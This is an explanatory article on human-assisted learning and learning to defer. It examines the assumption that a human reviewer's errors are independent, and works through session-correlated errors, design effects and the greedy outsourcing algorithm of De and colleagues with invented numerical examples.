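# Correlated human annotations and the independence assumption in human-assisted learning

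## Sending decisions to people, and why their errors are assumed independent

A clinic has 200 eye scans to check for diabetic damage to the retina. A classifier, a program trained on labelled scans to sort new ones into healthy and diseased, decides 180 of them by itself. It sends the other 20 to one doctor, who reads them in a single afternoon. Dividing decisions this way is called human-assisted learning. Researchers have proposed it for reading X-rays, moderating online comments and other work where neither the program nor the person is better on every case.

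Outsourcing means sending a case to a human reviewer instead of letting the model decide it. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, here 90%. A session is a sitting in which one reviewer judges several cases, like the doctor's afternoon.

To pick the 20 scans, an algorithm needs an estimate of how the doctor would do on each one. *Classification Under Human Assistance* (De, Okati and colleagues, 2020) calls this the human error per sample and writes it c(x, y), where x is the case (here, the image) and y is its true label. It is the expected loss when a person decides that case. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, c(x, y) is the probability of a wrong answer, so a doctor who would misread a certain scan one time in ten has an error of 0.1 on it.

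### The case-by-case rule

In learning to defer, a system learns from data both how to label cases and when to defer, or outsource, a case to a person. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace the idea to a 2018 paper by Madras and colleagues. Earlier work let a classifier abstain for a fixed penalty, without modeling whoever then handled the case. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, the classifier answers whenever it is at least 90% sure. Learning to defer replaces the fixed penalty with a particular person's error on a particular case.

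Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the problem its usual form. The system has a classifier h, which outputs a label, and a rejector r, which outputs 0 to keep the case or 1 to defer it. Writing m for the expert's answer, and 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, the loss of the whole system is

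L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ].

For any one case only one of the two terms counts, and the choice made for that case leaves the terms for all other cases alone. So the average is smallest when the system makes the better choice at each x separately. That gives the case-by-case rule: defer if

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over labels k of P(y = k | x).

The left side is the expert's chance of being right, and the right side is that of the best possible classifier. A case goes to the expert if she is more likely to be right than the model. If the model has a 95% chance of being right on one scan and the doctor has 92%, the scan stays with the model. If the model has a 70% chance on another scan and the doctor has 85%, the doctor gets it, even though she is less likely to be right on it than on the first. She can beat even the best possible classifier because she may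 know things that are not in the image, such as the patient's history.

The rule doesn't limit how many cases go to the doctor. De and colleagues add a limit because people usually want payment for each case they judge. Their algorithm trains the classifier and picks the cases together. If the classifier is already trained, a cap of 20 changes the rule only a little. The doctor gets the 20 scans on which their chance of being right most exceeds the model's, minus any on which the model is better.

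With or without the cap, the two numbers compared for a scan depend only on that scan, not on how many scans the doctor has already read or what the last one showed. Mozannar and Sontag treat the training data similarly. They assume a list of triples (x, y, m), where x is a case, y is its true label and m is the expert's answer, drawn from a distribution that depends only on x and y.

### What independence means

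Annotations are independent if, for a given set of cases, an error on one gives no information about errors on the others. Suppose the doctor has a 10% chance of misreading each of two scans. If her errors are independent, she misreads both with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that she misreads the second is still 10% given that she misread the first. If that chance is instead 30%, the errors are dependent, and she misreads both with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, even though her error rate on each scan, averaged over many afternoons, is still 10%.

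The independence assumption doesn't require the cases to be equally hard. In *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016) give every pair of worker and question its own probability of a correct answer, so a worker may be nearly certain on one question and close to guessing on another. They then make what they call the standard assumption, that all the responses are mutually independent given these probabilities and the true answers. The condition "for a given set of cases" matters because blurred scans produce more errors than sharp ones, and someone who saw only the error counts could mistake the effect of blurred scans for a temporary decline in the worker's performance.

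Independence also differs from agreement, which concerns two or more reviewers judging the same case. Two doctors who are each right on 90% of scans, with unrelated errors, will give the same answer on 82% of them (both right on 81%, both wrong on 1%), mostly because each is usually right. In an early medical example, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) asked ten anaesthetists to judge from records whether 200 patients were fit for an operation. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance, and used a separate technique to estimate the error in the judgments. Kappa is the same whatever order the patients are listed in, so it cannot show whether an anaesthetist who misjudged one patient was more likely to misjudge the next.

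### How one reviewer's decisions can depend on each other

A shared session shift is a condition that raises or lowers error on every case in a session. For example, the doctor might misread the grading instructions one day and call every borderline scan healthy. Carry-over occurs when one case, or the decision on it, affects the judgment of the next. After three diseased scans in a row, she might hesitate to call a fourth one diseased. A workload effect is a change in accuracy caused by the number of cases the reviewer has already judged. She might miss a small bleed on the nineteenth scan that she would have caught on the second. Items shown together can also influence how each is judged. A mildly damaged retina might pass for healthy because the three beside it on the screen are much worse.

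When items are shown together, a person's judgment of any item can influence their judgment of any other, whereas carry-over runs only from earlier items to later ones. Showing items in batches is common in crowdsourcing, where many people label data online for small payments. *Debiasing Crowdsourced Batches* explains that this saves time and money for whoever runs the task, because they can explain the instructions or background once for a whole batch. Analysts usually still assume that the labels within a batch are independent.

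The right change depends on which of these causes is present. Reordering the 20 scans may substantially reduce carry-over, but it won't correct misread instructions. If the doctor tires, sending 10 scans instead of 20 helps.

Misread instructions and workload effects also break different assumptions. Misread instructions can make the doctor's errors cluster without changing her average error on each scan over many afternoons. With a workload effect, if her error rate rises predictably from 5% on the first scan to 15% on the last, her errors may still be independent given each scan's position. But no single number c(x, y) describes a scan, because the number depends on where the scan is in the pile. Most algorithms for outsourcing assume both unrelated errors and a fixed error rate for each case, and "independence" often refers to both.

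### Why the assumption is usual

The most obvious benefit of assuming independence is that errors can be added up. De and colleagues assume that human annotations are independent, which lets them write the total human error as the sum of the human error per sample over the outsourced cases. Twenty scans with an expected error of 0.1 each give two expected errors in total, and a twenty-first scan adds only its own expected error. Without some such simplification, an algorithm might need a separate error figure for every possible set of outsourced scans, and there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 scans out of 200.

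The sum is valid only if each scan's expected error stays the same whichever other scans go into the pile. Independent errors are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Expected values add up even when errors are correlated, so a doctor whose misreadings all fall on bad afternoons still averages two per pile of twenty. The condition holds if errors shift together across a session for reasons unrelated to the choice of scans, but workload effects, carry-over and influence between neighbouring items generally violate it.

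The assumption has a longer history in statistics, where it is attractive because it turns likelihoods into products. Most people start from the model in Dawid and Skene (1979), *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. It addresses patient records in which several observers note the same fact about a patient, some of them wrongly, and nobody has the true value to check against. The aim is to estimate each observer's error rates without that value.

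The model gives each worker a confusion matrix. As Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, set it out, the entry in row k and column l is the probability that the worker answers l when the true label is k, so the diagonal holds the worker's accuracy on each class and the rest holds the various mistakes. Write θⱼ[k, l] for that entry for worker j, πₖ for the share of items whose true label is k, and yᵢⱼ for worker j's answer on item i. If every worker labels every item once, the probability of all the answers is

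∏ᵢ ( Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ[k, yᵢⱼ] ).

Each product sign stands for an independence assumption. The inner product runs across workers and implies that, given an item's true label, one worker's answer gives no information about another's. The outer product runs across items. Because each worker's matrix is fixed, it implies that, given the true labels, a worker's answers to different items are independent and follow the same matrix from the first item to the last. The matrix can account for a careless worker's high error rate, but under this assumption the errors must have no further pattern across items.

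Suppose 30% of scans show disease. Doctor A reports disease on 90% of diseased scans and 10% of healthy ones, and doctor B on 80% and 20%. If the doctors err independently, the probability that a scan is diseased and both report disease is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216. The probability that it is healthy and both report disease is 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.014. When both report disease, the scan is therefore diseased with probability 0.216 / 0.230, or about 94%. The probability that both doctors report disease on each of two given scans is 0.230 × 0.230, and each further such scan adds another factor of 0.230.

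The matrices are unknown in practice, so Dawid and Skene estimate them with the EM algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first step uses the current matrices to compute the probability of each true label, as in the example. The second tallies each worker's answers against those probabilities to produce new matrices. Because the second step is only a tally, the order of the items has no effect, and a worker whose errors all came in the last hour gets the same matrix as one whose errors were scattered through the day.

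Later models relax much of this but keep the products. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes several that let items differ in difficulty, for instance by adding a second matrix for each item, but still treat the answers as independent given the true label. It also describes an exception, built for text, in which a worker's answer depends on the true label and on that worker's previous answer. With five possible labels, even this mild dependence raises the number of free parameters per worker from 20, for an ordinary confusion matrix, to 100. Li and Yu warn that even the ordinary matrix often overfits small datasets, and many crowd workers label only a few items.

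The remaining reason is that many datasets don't record who judged what in which sitting, or in what order. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2020) presents a software package for the Dawid-Skene model and its relatives. The package's most detailed data format has three columns, for item, rater and rating. A more compact format drops the separate items and keeps only a count for each pattern of answers. In one example, five dentists look for decay in X-rays of teeth, and the first row records that all five called the tooth healthy in 1,880 cases. A model that multiplies the raters' probabilities together loses nothing by using these counts, but they can't show whether the dentists grew careless towards evening.

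In Dawid and Skene's own example, anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery from a standard form. One of them went through the forms three times, several weeks apart. Because the reviewer and the cases stayed the same, this was an excellent chance to look for a session shift. Dawid and Skene did not model the effect of time on those ratings, and neither did Pullin and colleagues when they reanalysed the data.

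Learning to defer follows the same practice. Mou and colleagues note that most existing systems assume the expert's behaviour is fixed, and their own baseline pools all its training data with no information about time. A system trained this way cannot learn that the doctor slows down or makes more mistakes after the fifteenth scan. To check for such changes, researchers have had to use records that preserve the order of decisions, such as those of judges, loan officers, baseball umpires and crowd workers.

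## A 2020 algorithm that divides cases between a classifier and a person

De and colleagues train the classifier and pick the doctor's scans together because a classifier trained on all 200 scans has to fit both the ordinary scans and the strange ones. If the 20 strangest go to the doctor, the classifier can be trained on only the other 180 and fit them better.

### The objective

The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a boundary. In the simplest version the boundary is a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. The SVM gives each case a score, w·Φ(x) + b, where Φ(x) is a list of numbers describing the case, w is a list of weights and b is a constant, the offset. The score is positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other. With y = +1 for a diseased scan and y = −1 for a healthy one, the SVM's loss on a scan is the hinge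 loss,

[1 − y · score]₊,

where [ ]₊ turns negative values into zero. A diseased scan with a score of 1.5 has a loss of 0. One with a score of 0.4 is on the correct side but too close to the boundary, and has a loss of 0.6. One with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 1.5.

De and colleagues measure the doctor in the same way, so the two losses are comparable. The human error per sample becomes c(x, y) = [1 − y · h(x)]₊, where h(x) is the doctor's score for the scan. This loss is no longer a probability of error, since a doctor who gives a diseased scan a score of only 0.2 is right but still has a loss of 0.8. The method also works with other measures of human error, as long as each case has its own value.

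Write V for the set of training cases, S for the outsourced ones and V∖S for the rest. The task is to choose S, w and b so as to minimise

Σ over V∖S of ( λ‖w‖² + [1 − yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b)]₊ ) + Σ over S of c(xᵢ, yᵢ),

with at most n cases in S. The first sum is the machine's loss. Its term λ‖w‖² is a penalty that keeps the boundary from following the training cases too closely, and λ sets its strength. The second sum is the human error.

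### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Standard methods quickly find the best boundary for a fixed S, and comparing two losses for each scan gives the best S once the boundary is fixed. Choosing both together is harder because every S has its own best boundary, and moving the boundary changes which scans are hard for the machine. Trying every possible set of 20 scans would mean training a separate classifier for each set.

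De and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for solving every instance exactly would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Their argument uses a special case in which the doctor never errs, the machine's loss is a squared error and λ is zero. Outsourcing a scan then has the same effect as deleting it, so the task is to choose which n points to delete so that a linear model fits the rest as well as possible. This is robust least-squares regression, which is known to be NP-hard.

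The printed proof has a gap, though, because it assumes that there are more features than cases and that the cases' feature vectors are linearly independent. A linear model then fits every case exactly, so it no longer matters which cases go to the person. De, Okati and colleagues (2019), in *Regression Under Human Assistance*, had already used the same argument for predicting numbers instead of classes, without that assumption.

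### Gain minus cost

An exact solution is impractical, so De and colleagues rewrite the objective to find a good approximate one. Let g(S) be the amount by which the machine's total loss falls when the scans in S are removed and the SVM is refitted to the rest. Let c(S) be the sum of the human errors on S. The total loss equals the loss under full automation minus g(S) − c(S). The loss under full automation doesn't depend on S, so minimising the total loss means maximising g(S) − c(S).

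This example uses three scans with invented numbers. A and B are unusual diseased scans that look alike, and both shift the classifier's boundary in the wrong direction. If only one of them is removed, the other still shifts it. C is an ordinary scan that is slightly difficult for the classifier.

| Outsourced scans | Gain g | Cost c | g − c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
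| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A and C | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B and C | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A, B and C | 7 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The gain g is monotone, as it is for the SVM in general, so adding a scan to the outsourced set never lowers g. The penalty λ‖w‖² applies once for each case the machine keeps, so outsourcing even a scan that the machine classifies perfectly raises g.

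A function is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that a scan adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one inside it. Here g is not submodular, because B adds 2 by itself but 4 once A is in the set. It is still weakly submodular, a looser property that limits how much a group can gain beyond the separate gains of its members. A and B add 2 + 2 = 4 separately and 6 together, a ratio of 2/3. This is the lowest ratio for any combination in the table, so it is the submodularity ratio of g, written γ, which is 1 for a submodular function.

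The cost c is modular, so a scan adds the same amount to the cost of any set it joins. Scan B adds 1 whether or not scan A is in the set.

De and colleagues assume independence immediately after stating the objective, which makes the cost modular. The algorithm then needs only one number for each scan, regardless of what else the doctor has to read.

### The algorithm, line by line

Harshaw, Feldman and colleagues (2019), in *Submodular Maximization Beyond Non-negativity*, designed the algorithm for problems of this form, such as choosing products to sell when g is revenue and c is their cost. The algorithm is greedy, meaning that it adds the case that looks best at each step and never removes one. It also distorts the objective by giving the gain less weight in early rounds.

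1. Start with S empty.
2. In round i, counting from 0 to n − 1, set the weight ωᵢ = (1 − γ/n)^(n − i − 1).
3. For each case k that the machine still has, compute ωᵢ · [g(S with k added) − g(S)] − c(k). Find the case with the highest value.
4. If that value is above zero, add the case to S. Otherwise leave S alone for this round.
5. After n rounds, return S.

In the example, suppose the doctor can take two scans. The weight is 2/3 in the first round and 1 in the second. In the first round, A and B each have a value of 2/3 × 2 − 1 = 0.33, and C has 2/3 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.17. A and B are tied, so suppose the algorithm takes A. In the second round, B has a value of 4 − 1 = 3 and C has only 0.5, so the algorithm adds B. A and B are the best possible pair, with a net gain of 4.

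The weights protect against a mistake that an ordinary greedy algorithm can make. Suppose scan D would bring a gain of 2 at a human cost of 1.4. Scans E and F would each bring half of that gain at a cost of 0.45, but would add nothing after D is chosen. Ordinary greedy takes D because its net gain is 0.6, against 0.55 for E or F, and then stops. Choosing E and F instead would give a net gain of 1.1. With γ = 1 and a limit of two scans, the first weight is 1/2. Subtracting cost from the weighted gain gives 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 for D and 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05 for E, so the algorithm takes E and then F. The low early weight favours scans with a high gain relative to their cost. The weight rises over the rounds, so a scan that fails the test in line 4 can pass it later.

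Line 3 is the slowest step because each value of g requires retraining the SVM without the outsourced scans. Choosing 20 of 200 scans means training it about 3,800 times. The algorithm looks up the human cost of each scan only once. A randomised version by Harshaw and colleagues examines only a random sample of cases in each round. In the largest experiment by De and colleagues, this version cut the time per round from 10.79 seconds to 0.97.

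### What the guarantee requires

If OPT is the best possible set, the algorithm returns a set S with

g(S) − c(S) ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) · g(OPT) − c(OPT).

When γ = 1, the bound guarantees at least 63% of the best set's gain, minus that set's full cost. In the example with A, B and C, γ is 2/3, so the bound is 0.49 × 6 − 2, or about 0.9, well below the 4 the algorithm reached.

The proof by Harshaw and colleagues requires the gain to be non-negative, monotone and weakly submodular, and the cost to be non-negative and modular. It uses modularity twice. Adding a case to S must raise the total cost by exactly that case's own cost, and the individual costs of the cases in OPT must add up to the cost of OPT. Both steps fail if the doctor's error on one scan depends on which other scans are assigned to the doctor.

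For SVMs, De and colleagues also limit the number of outsourced cases, so that the machine keeps enough examples of both classes. The limit is the size of the smaller class, minus an allowance for how much the two classes overlap.

The guarantee is weak if γ is small, and De and colleagues could prove only a very small lower bound on γ. For an SVM with an offset, the kind they used in their experiments, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of training cases. With 240 cases, their formula for the linear version gives at most about 0.002. The algorithm is then guaranteed only 0.2% of the best gain, minus the full human cost. That amount is negative unless the doctor is almost perfect, and when it is negative, sending the doctor no cases would do better. Without the offset, the bound doesn't depend on the number of cases, but it never exceeds 0.125. The true γ may be much higher,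 and De and colleagues call for tighter bounds to account for how well the algorithm performs in practice.

The algorithm also needs γ as an input, but its true value is unknown. Following a method from Harshaw and colleagues, De and colleagues run the algorithm with a series of guesses for γ that start at 1 and shrink by a fixed proportion each time, then keep the best set.

### Experiments with a simulated doctor

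The algorithm picks among training scans, whose true labels are known. New scans have no labels, so De and colleagues train a second model to imitate its choices. In their medical experiments, this model has one input, the new scan's distance from the SVM's boundary. It decides about each scan without information about what the doctor has already read.

They tested the method on three public sets of eye images, using 60% of each set for training and 40% for testing:

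| Dataset | Images | Condition graded | Error rate of the simulated doctor alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messidor | 400 | Retinopathy (damage to the retina) | 15% |
| Stare | 373 | Retinal haemorrhage | 14% |
| Aptos | 705 | Diabetic retinopathy | 20% |

One expert had graded each image for severity on a four- or five-point scale. De and colleagues counted the two lowest grades as healthy and the rest as diseased. They used the expert's grade as the true answer and had no second human opinion to use as the doctor's, so they simulated one.

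The simulation uses a list of weights for each true grade. For a Messidor image of grade 1, the weights for answering 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 3, 3, 1 and 1. The program draws a set of probabilities that matches these proportions on average, then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. The simulated doctor therefore calls a grade 1 eye diseased 25% of the time. For grade 4, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 4 and 6, so the doctor misses the disease 2% of the time. De and colleagues chose different weights for each dataset so that the doctor would be better than the machine on Messidor and Stare and worse on Aptos.

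De and colleagues compared the algorithm with two simpler methods that train the SVM on every case first. One then outsources the cases closest to the boundary, and the other outsources those where the machine's predicted error most exceeds the human's. The new algorithm and its randomised version made fewer errors than both methods at most of the outsourcing levels tested, which went up to 20% of cases. They also did better than the doctor alone and the machine alone. When the researchers made the simulated doctor much worse on Aptos, outsourcing stopped helping.

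These results support training the classifier and choosing the person's cases together, since the simpler methods had access to the same kind of human help. They can't test the independence assumption, because the program draws each of the simulated doctor's answers separately, without modeling fatigue or bad days, which makes the errors independent by construction. Errors were also independent by construction in an experiment on 400 artificial cases, in which the simulated person was wrong 19% of the time. The algorithm beat the simpler methods by a wide margin in that experiment, and it gave the person fewer cases than the limit allowed when human error was high.

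De and colleagues acknowledge the gap in their conclusion. They give the example of annotations that are correlated "when a single user sequentially reviews a set of items in a session", and they propose designing algorithms that account for the correlation. Such a session is realistic, since one doctor could easily read 20% of the Messidor test images, or 32 scans, in a sitting.

### The earlier version for regression

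The 2019 paper applies the same idea to ridge regression, which predicts a number, such as a severity score, using a linear formula fitted with a penalty on large weights. The human errors again form a sum with one term for each case. The paper uses an ordinary greedy algorithm, without the changing weights of the distorted version that the group adopted a year later for SVMs. On most datasets and levels of outsourcing, the ordinary algorithm beat several alternatives, including the distorted version.

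The ordinary greedy algorithm always outsources as many cases as it is allowed to. Under certain conditions on the human error and the penalty, De and colleagues prove that outsourcing one more case always lowers the training objective. This can be true even for a case on which the person is worse than the machine, because outsourcing the case also removes its share of the penalty. Outsourcing such a case improves the objective but makes the predictions worse.

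De and colleagues showed the effect in an experiment on the eye images, where they gave the simulated doctor almost no error on some images and a large error on the others. As more images were outsourced, the overall error fell until the doctor had all the images they were good at, and then it rose. It rose only because the remaining images were ones the doctor was bad at, since the doctor's accuracy on a given image didn't depend on how many others were outsourced. The 2020 algorithm has some protection against this because line 4 lets it refuse to outsource a case when the human error is too high.

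The 2019 experiments also include real human judgments. Three to five crowd workers had scored each of about 25,000 tweets for the severity of hate speech. De and colleagues used the average score for each tweet as the true score and a randomly chosen worker's score as the human prediction. The errors are real, but choosing at random mixes the workers together and loses the order in which each of them worked.

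### Later work by the same group

Both algorithms handle only linear models and SVMs. For that reason, three members of the group, Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, left them out of a comparison in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), which extended the approach to neural networks. Triage is their word for deciding whether the classifier or a person handles each case.

Okati and colleagues still model human error case by case, assuming that the human answer to a case x comes from a distribution P(h | x) that depends only on x. They prove that the best rule for any given model is still to compare the expected losses of the model and the human on each case, with a margin that depends on how many cases may be outsourced. Training alternates between applying this rule to the training cases and improving the network on the cases it keeps.

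Okati and colleagues tested the method on 24,783 of the hate speech tweets and on 10,000 images of galaxies, each with labels from more than 30 people. The labels are real, but the experiment treats them much as the 2019 one did. It takes the majority label as the truth and draws the human answer to each test case at random, in proportion to the votes. Errors were lowest when the method could outsource up to 80% of the tweets and up to 60% of the galaxies. Limits that high would mean thousands of human judgments, yet the simulated human is as accurate on the last as on the first. The paper does not mention sessions among its open problems.

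*Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022), also from this group, concerns what other experts would say about a case that one expert has already judged. It assumes that the experts do not communicate before forming an opinion. This assumption does not specify how one person's judgments of many cases are related.

The group came closest to modeling sessions in its work on shared control, where a person and a machine take turns at a task such as driving. Each action affects the next situation, so the decisions are no longer separate. But in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020), the probability that a person takes a given action depends only on the current state, such as the position of the car and the traffic around it. How the person got to that state and how long they have been driving have no effect. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla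 and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption.

Straitouri and colleagues account for one way that working with a machine can affect a person. Switching control back and forth adds mental load, so people may drive worse than they did in records of them driving alone. Training therefore has two stages, first on records of the person driving alone and then on data from the person and the machine driving together. This approach beat several alternatives in a simulated driving task.

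They also note that a person whose behaviour depends on the past can sometimes fit the model if the state includes more information. For the doctor, the state might include the number of scans read so far and the last diagnosis. Straitouri and colleagues left to future work the more general problem, in which the current state is not enough to predict what the person will do.

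## What a good or bad session changes in the calculation

De and colleagues proposed future work on correlated annotations, but the session they describe could cause two problems. The doctor's errors on 20 scans may rise and fall together because she is having a good or bad afternoon. This correlation changes how widely the number of errors varies, but not the expected number. Her chance of misreading one scan may also depend on which other scans are in the pile, and that dependence changes the expected number of errors.

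### The expected total stays the same

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a doctor's sessions are good and 20% are bad. She misreads 5% of scans in a good session and 45% in a bad one. All scans are equally hard, her errors are independent given the session's quality, and nobody knows beforehand whether a session will be good or bad.

Her expected error on any one scan is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.13. Let Zᵢ be 1 if she misreads scan i and 0 if she reads it correctly. For a pile of 20,

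E[Z₁ + … + Z₂₀] = E[Z₁] + … + E[Z₂₀] = 20 × 0.13 = 2.6.

The first equality holds for any variables, however strongly correlated. She averages one error in a good session and nine in a bad one, so counting by session gives the same answer, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6.

So De and colleagues don't need errors to be independent for their sum, as long as each scan's mean error is fixed. An algorithm that minimises the expected total would pick the same scans for this doctor as for one who errs independently on 13% of scans every day, and the greedy algorithm's guarantee would still hold.

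However, the 13% has to be an average over good and bad sessions. A clinic that measured the doctor only on good days would expect 1 error in 20 scans instead of 2.6.

### How widely the total varies

The number of errors in 20 scans has a standard deviation of 1.50 if the errors are independent, and 3.46 if the doctor reads all the scans in one session. If four doctors like this one read five scans each, and the quality of each doctor's session is unrelated to that of the others, the standard deviation is 2.08.

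All three figures come from one formula. The error on a single scan has variance v = 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131. The doctor misreads both of two given scans from the same session with probability 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.45² = 0.0425. If her errors were independent, that probability would be 0.13² = 0.0169. The difference, 0.0256, is the covariance of the two errors. Dividing it by v gives their intraclass correlation, ρ = 0.226, or about 0.23.

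The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every pair, counted twice. A session of m scans has m variances and m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the variance of its error count is

m·v + m(m − 1)·ρv = m·v · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The term in brackets is the variance factor, which survey statisticians call the design effect. Anglin (2026) gives the same formula in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* and credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. Anglin applies it to texts grouped by author, since a classifier may do unusually well or badly on one author's texts. Here, the scans are grouped by session. The factor is 1 + 19 × 0.226 = 5.3 for 20 scans in one session and 1.9 for five.

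The larger variance makes both perfect and very bad sessions more common. The doctor reads all 20 scans correctly in 29% of sessions, compared with 6% if her errors were independent, and makes eight or more errors in 15% of sessions, compared with 0.2%. A clinic that cares only about its yearly total can ignore this, but one that can recall at most five patients a week to correct a diagnosis would do better to split the pile among four doctors. Splitting helps only to the extent that the doctors' bad sessions are unrelated, so it wouldn't help with errors caused by a misprinted instruction sheet that they all use.

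A ρ of 0.23 is fairly high. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, on students taught in groups, puts most intraclass correlations between 0 and 0.20. For survey interviewers, *The anchoring method* cites averages of 0.002 to 0.02 across nine telephone surveys, but also values around 0.30 for biometric measurements. Even a small ρ can have a large effect, because the formula multiplies it by m − 1. With 35 respondents per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03, the variance doubles. In a large American telephone survey on health, interviewers raised the variance of some state-level estimates tenfold or more. Researchers have published over 1,000 papers from its data, with little sign that they allowed for this.

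Those figures describe the answers that interviewers collect, which may behave differently from a doctor's errors, so a clinic would have to estimate ρ from its own records. Ideally it would assign scans to sessions at random. According to *The anchoring method*, standard methods can find correlations that have nothing to do with the interviewer when assignment isn't random. If the hardest scans always arrived on Mondays, for example, the doctor would seem to perform worse on Mondays even if the doctor worked equally well every day.

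### What 100 checked answers are worth

To decide which scans to outsource, the clinic needs to know the doctor's error rate. Say it checks 100 of her answers, from five sessions of 20. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the variance factor, 100 / 5.3, so the 100 answers are about as informative about her error rate as 19 independent ones. The standard error of the estimate is 7.7 percentage points, compared with the 3.4 the clinic would calculate if it treated the answers as independent.

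The probability that all five sessions are good ones is 0.8⁵, or about a third. The clinic would then estimate the doctor's error rate at about 5%. If its classifier errs on 10% of some group of scans, the clinic would send those scans to the doctor, who actually errs on 13%.

More sessions help much more than longer ones:

| How the clinic collects 100 answers | Effective sample size |
| --- | --- |
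| 1 session of 100 | 4.3 |
| 5 sessions of 20 | 19 |
| 20 sessions of 5 | 52 |
| 100 sessions of 1 | 100 |

The effective sample size of a single session never exceeds 1/ρ, here 4.4, however long the session lasts. The doctor reaches 3.8 by the twentieth scan, so the next 80 add only about half an independent answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies this limit to language models that rate the same item ten times. On one set of items, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, which made the ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses the same formula for a panel of different models.

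An effective sample size of 19 is still too large for calculating a confidence interval, because five sessions also give a poor estimate of how much sessions differ. Anglin therefore reduces the effective sample size again when there are few groups. The correction divides the usual cutoff from the normal distribution (1.96 for a 95% interval) by the larger cutoff from a t distribution, squares the result, and multiplies the effective sample size by it. The t distribution has one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups, so with five sessions its cutoff is 2.78, and the effective sample size falls from 19 to about 9.

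Anglin tested the correction in simulations. The classifier was right on 90% of texts on average, but it was more accurate for some authors than for others (ρ of about 0.1). With 20 authors and about 30 texts each, one type of 95% interval contained the true value 93.0% of the time after the first adjustment and 94.7% after both. The second adjustment therefore makes little difference with 20 groups, but it matters for a clinic with five.

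### Learning from the first few answers

Correlation also has a use. If the clinic can check some answers while the session is under way, it can estimate whether the session is a bad one. Two errors in the first five answers have probability 10 × 0.45² × 0.55³ in a bad session and 10 × 0.05² × 0.95³ in a good one. Weighting these by 0.2 and 0.8 gives

0.0674 / (0.0674 + 0.0171) = 0.80,

so the session is bad with a probability of about 80%. The expected error on the next scan is 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.20 × 0.05, or about 37%.

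| Errors in the first five answers | How often this happens | Probability of a bad session | Expected error on the next scan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 80% | 37% |
| 3 or more | 8.2% | 99% | 45% |

If the doctor makes one error in the first five scans, the clinic learns almost nothing about the session, because one error is about equally likely in good and bad sessions. Suppose the classifier would err on 20% of the remaining 15 scans. Before the session, the doctor is the better choice, with an expected error rate of 13%, but two errors in the first five are enough to change the decision. If she reads the remaining 15 regardless, the expected number of errors on them is 1.95. If the clinic gives them back to the classifier whenever she makes two or more errors in the first five, the expected number falls to 1.43, about a quarter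 less.

The check would be useless if the doctor's errors were independent and the clinic already knew her error rate, because she would still err on 13% of the remaining scans after a bad start. The clinic also needs correct answers within minutes, so it might have to start each session with five scans whose diagnosis is already settled, which takes up some of the doctor's time.

### When the error depends on the rest of the pile

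So far the doctor's average error on a scan has been the same in every pile. The simplest way to drop this condition is to add a term for each pair of scans:

c(S) = Σ cᵢ + Σ dᵢⱼ.

The first sum runs over the scans in the pile S, and the second over the pairs in it. The number cᵢ is the expected error on scan i when the doctor reads it alone, and dᵢⱼ is the change in expected error when scans i and j are in the same pile. Adding scan k to the pile changes the total expected error by cₖ plus the sum of dᵢₖ over every scan i already there. The total is therefore modular only if all the pair terms are zero.

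A workload effect fits this form. Suppose the doctor errs on 5% of first scans, and each scan she reads raises her error rate on later ones by half a percentage point. Every pair term is then 0.005. Her error rate on the twentieth scan is 14.5%, and the expected number of errors over all twenty is 1.95 instead of 1. A twenty-first scan adds 0.15 expected errors, but would add only 0.05 if she read it first.

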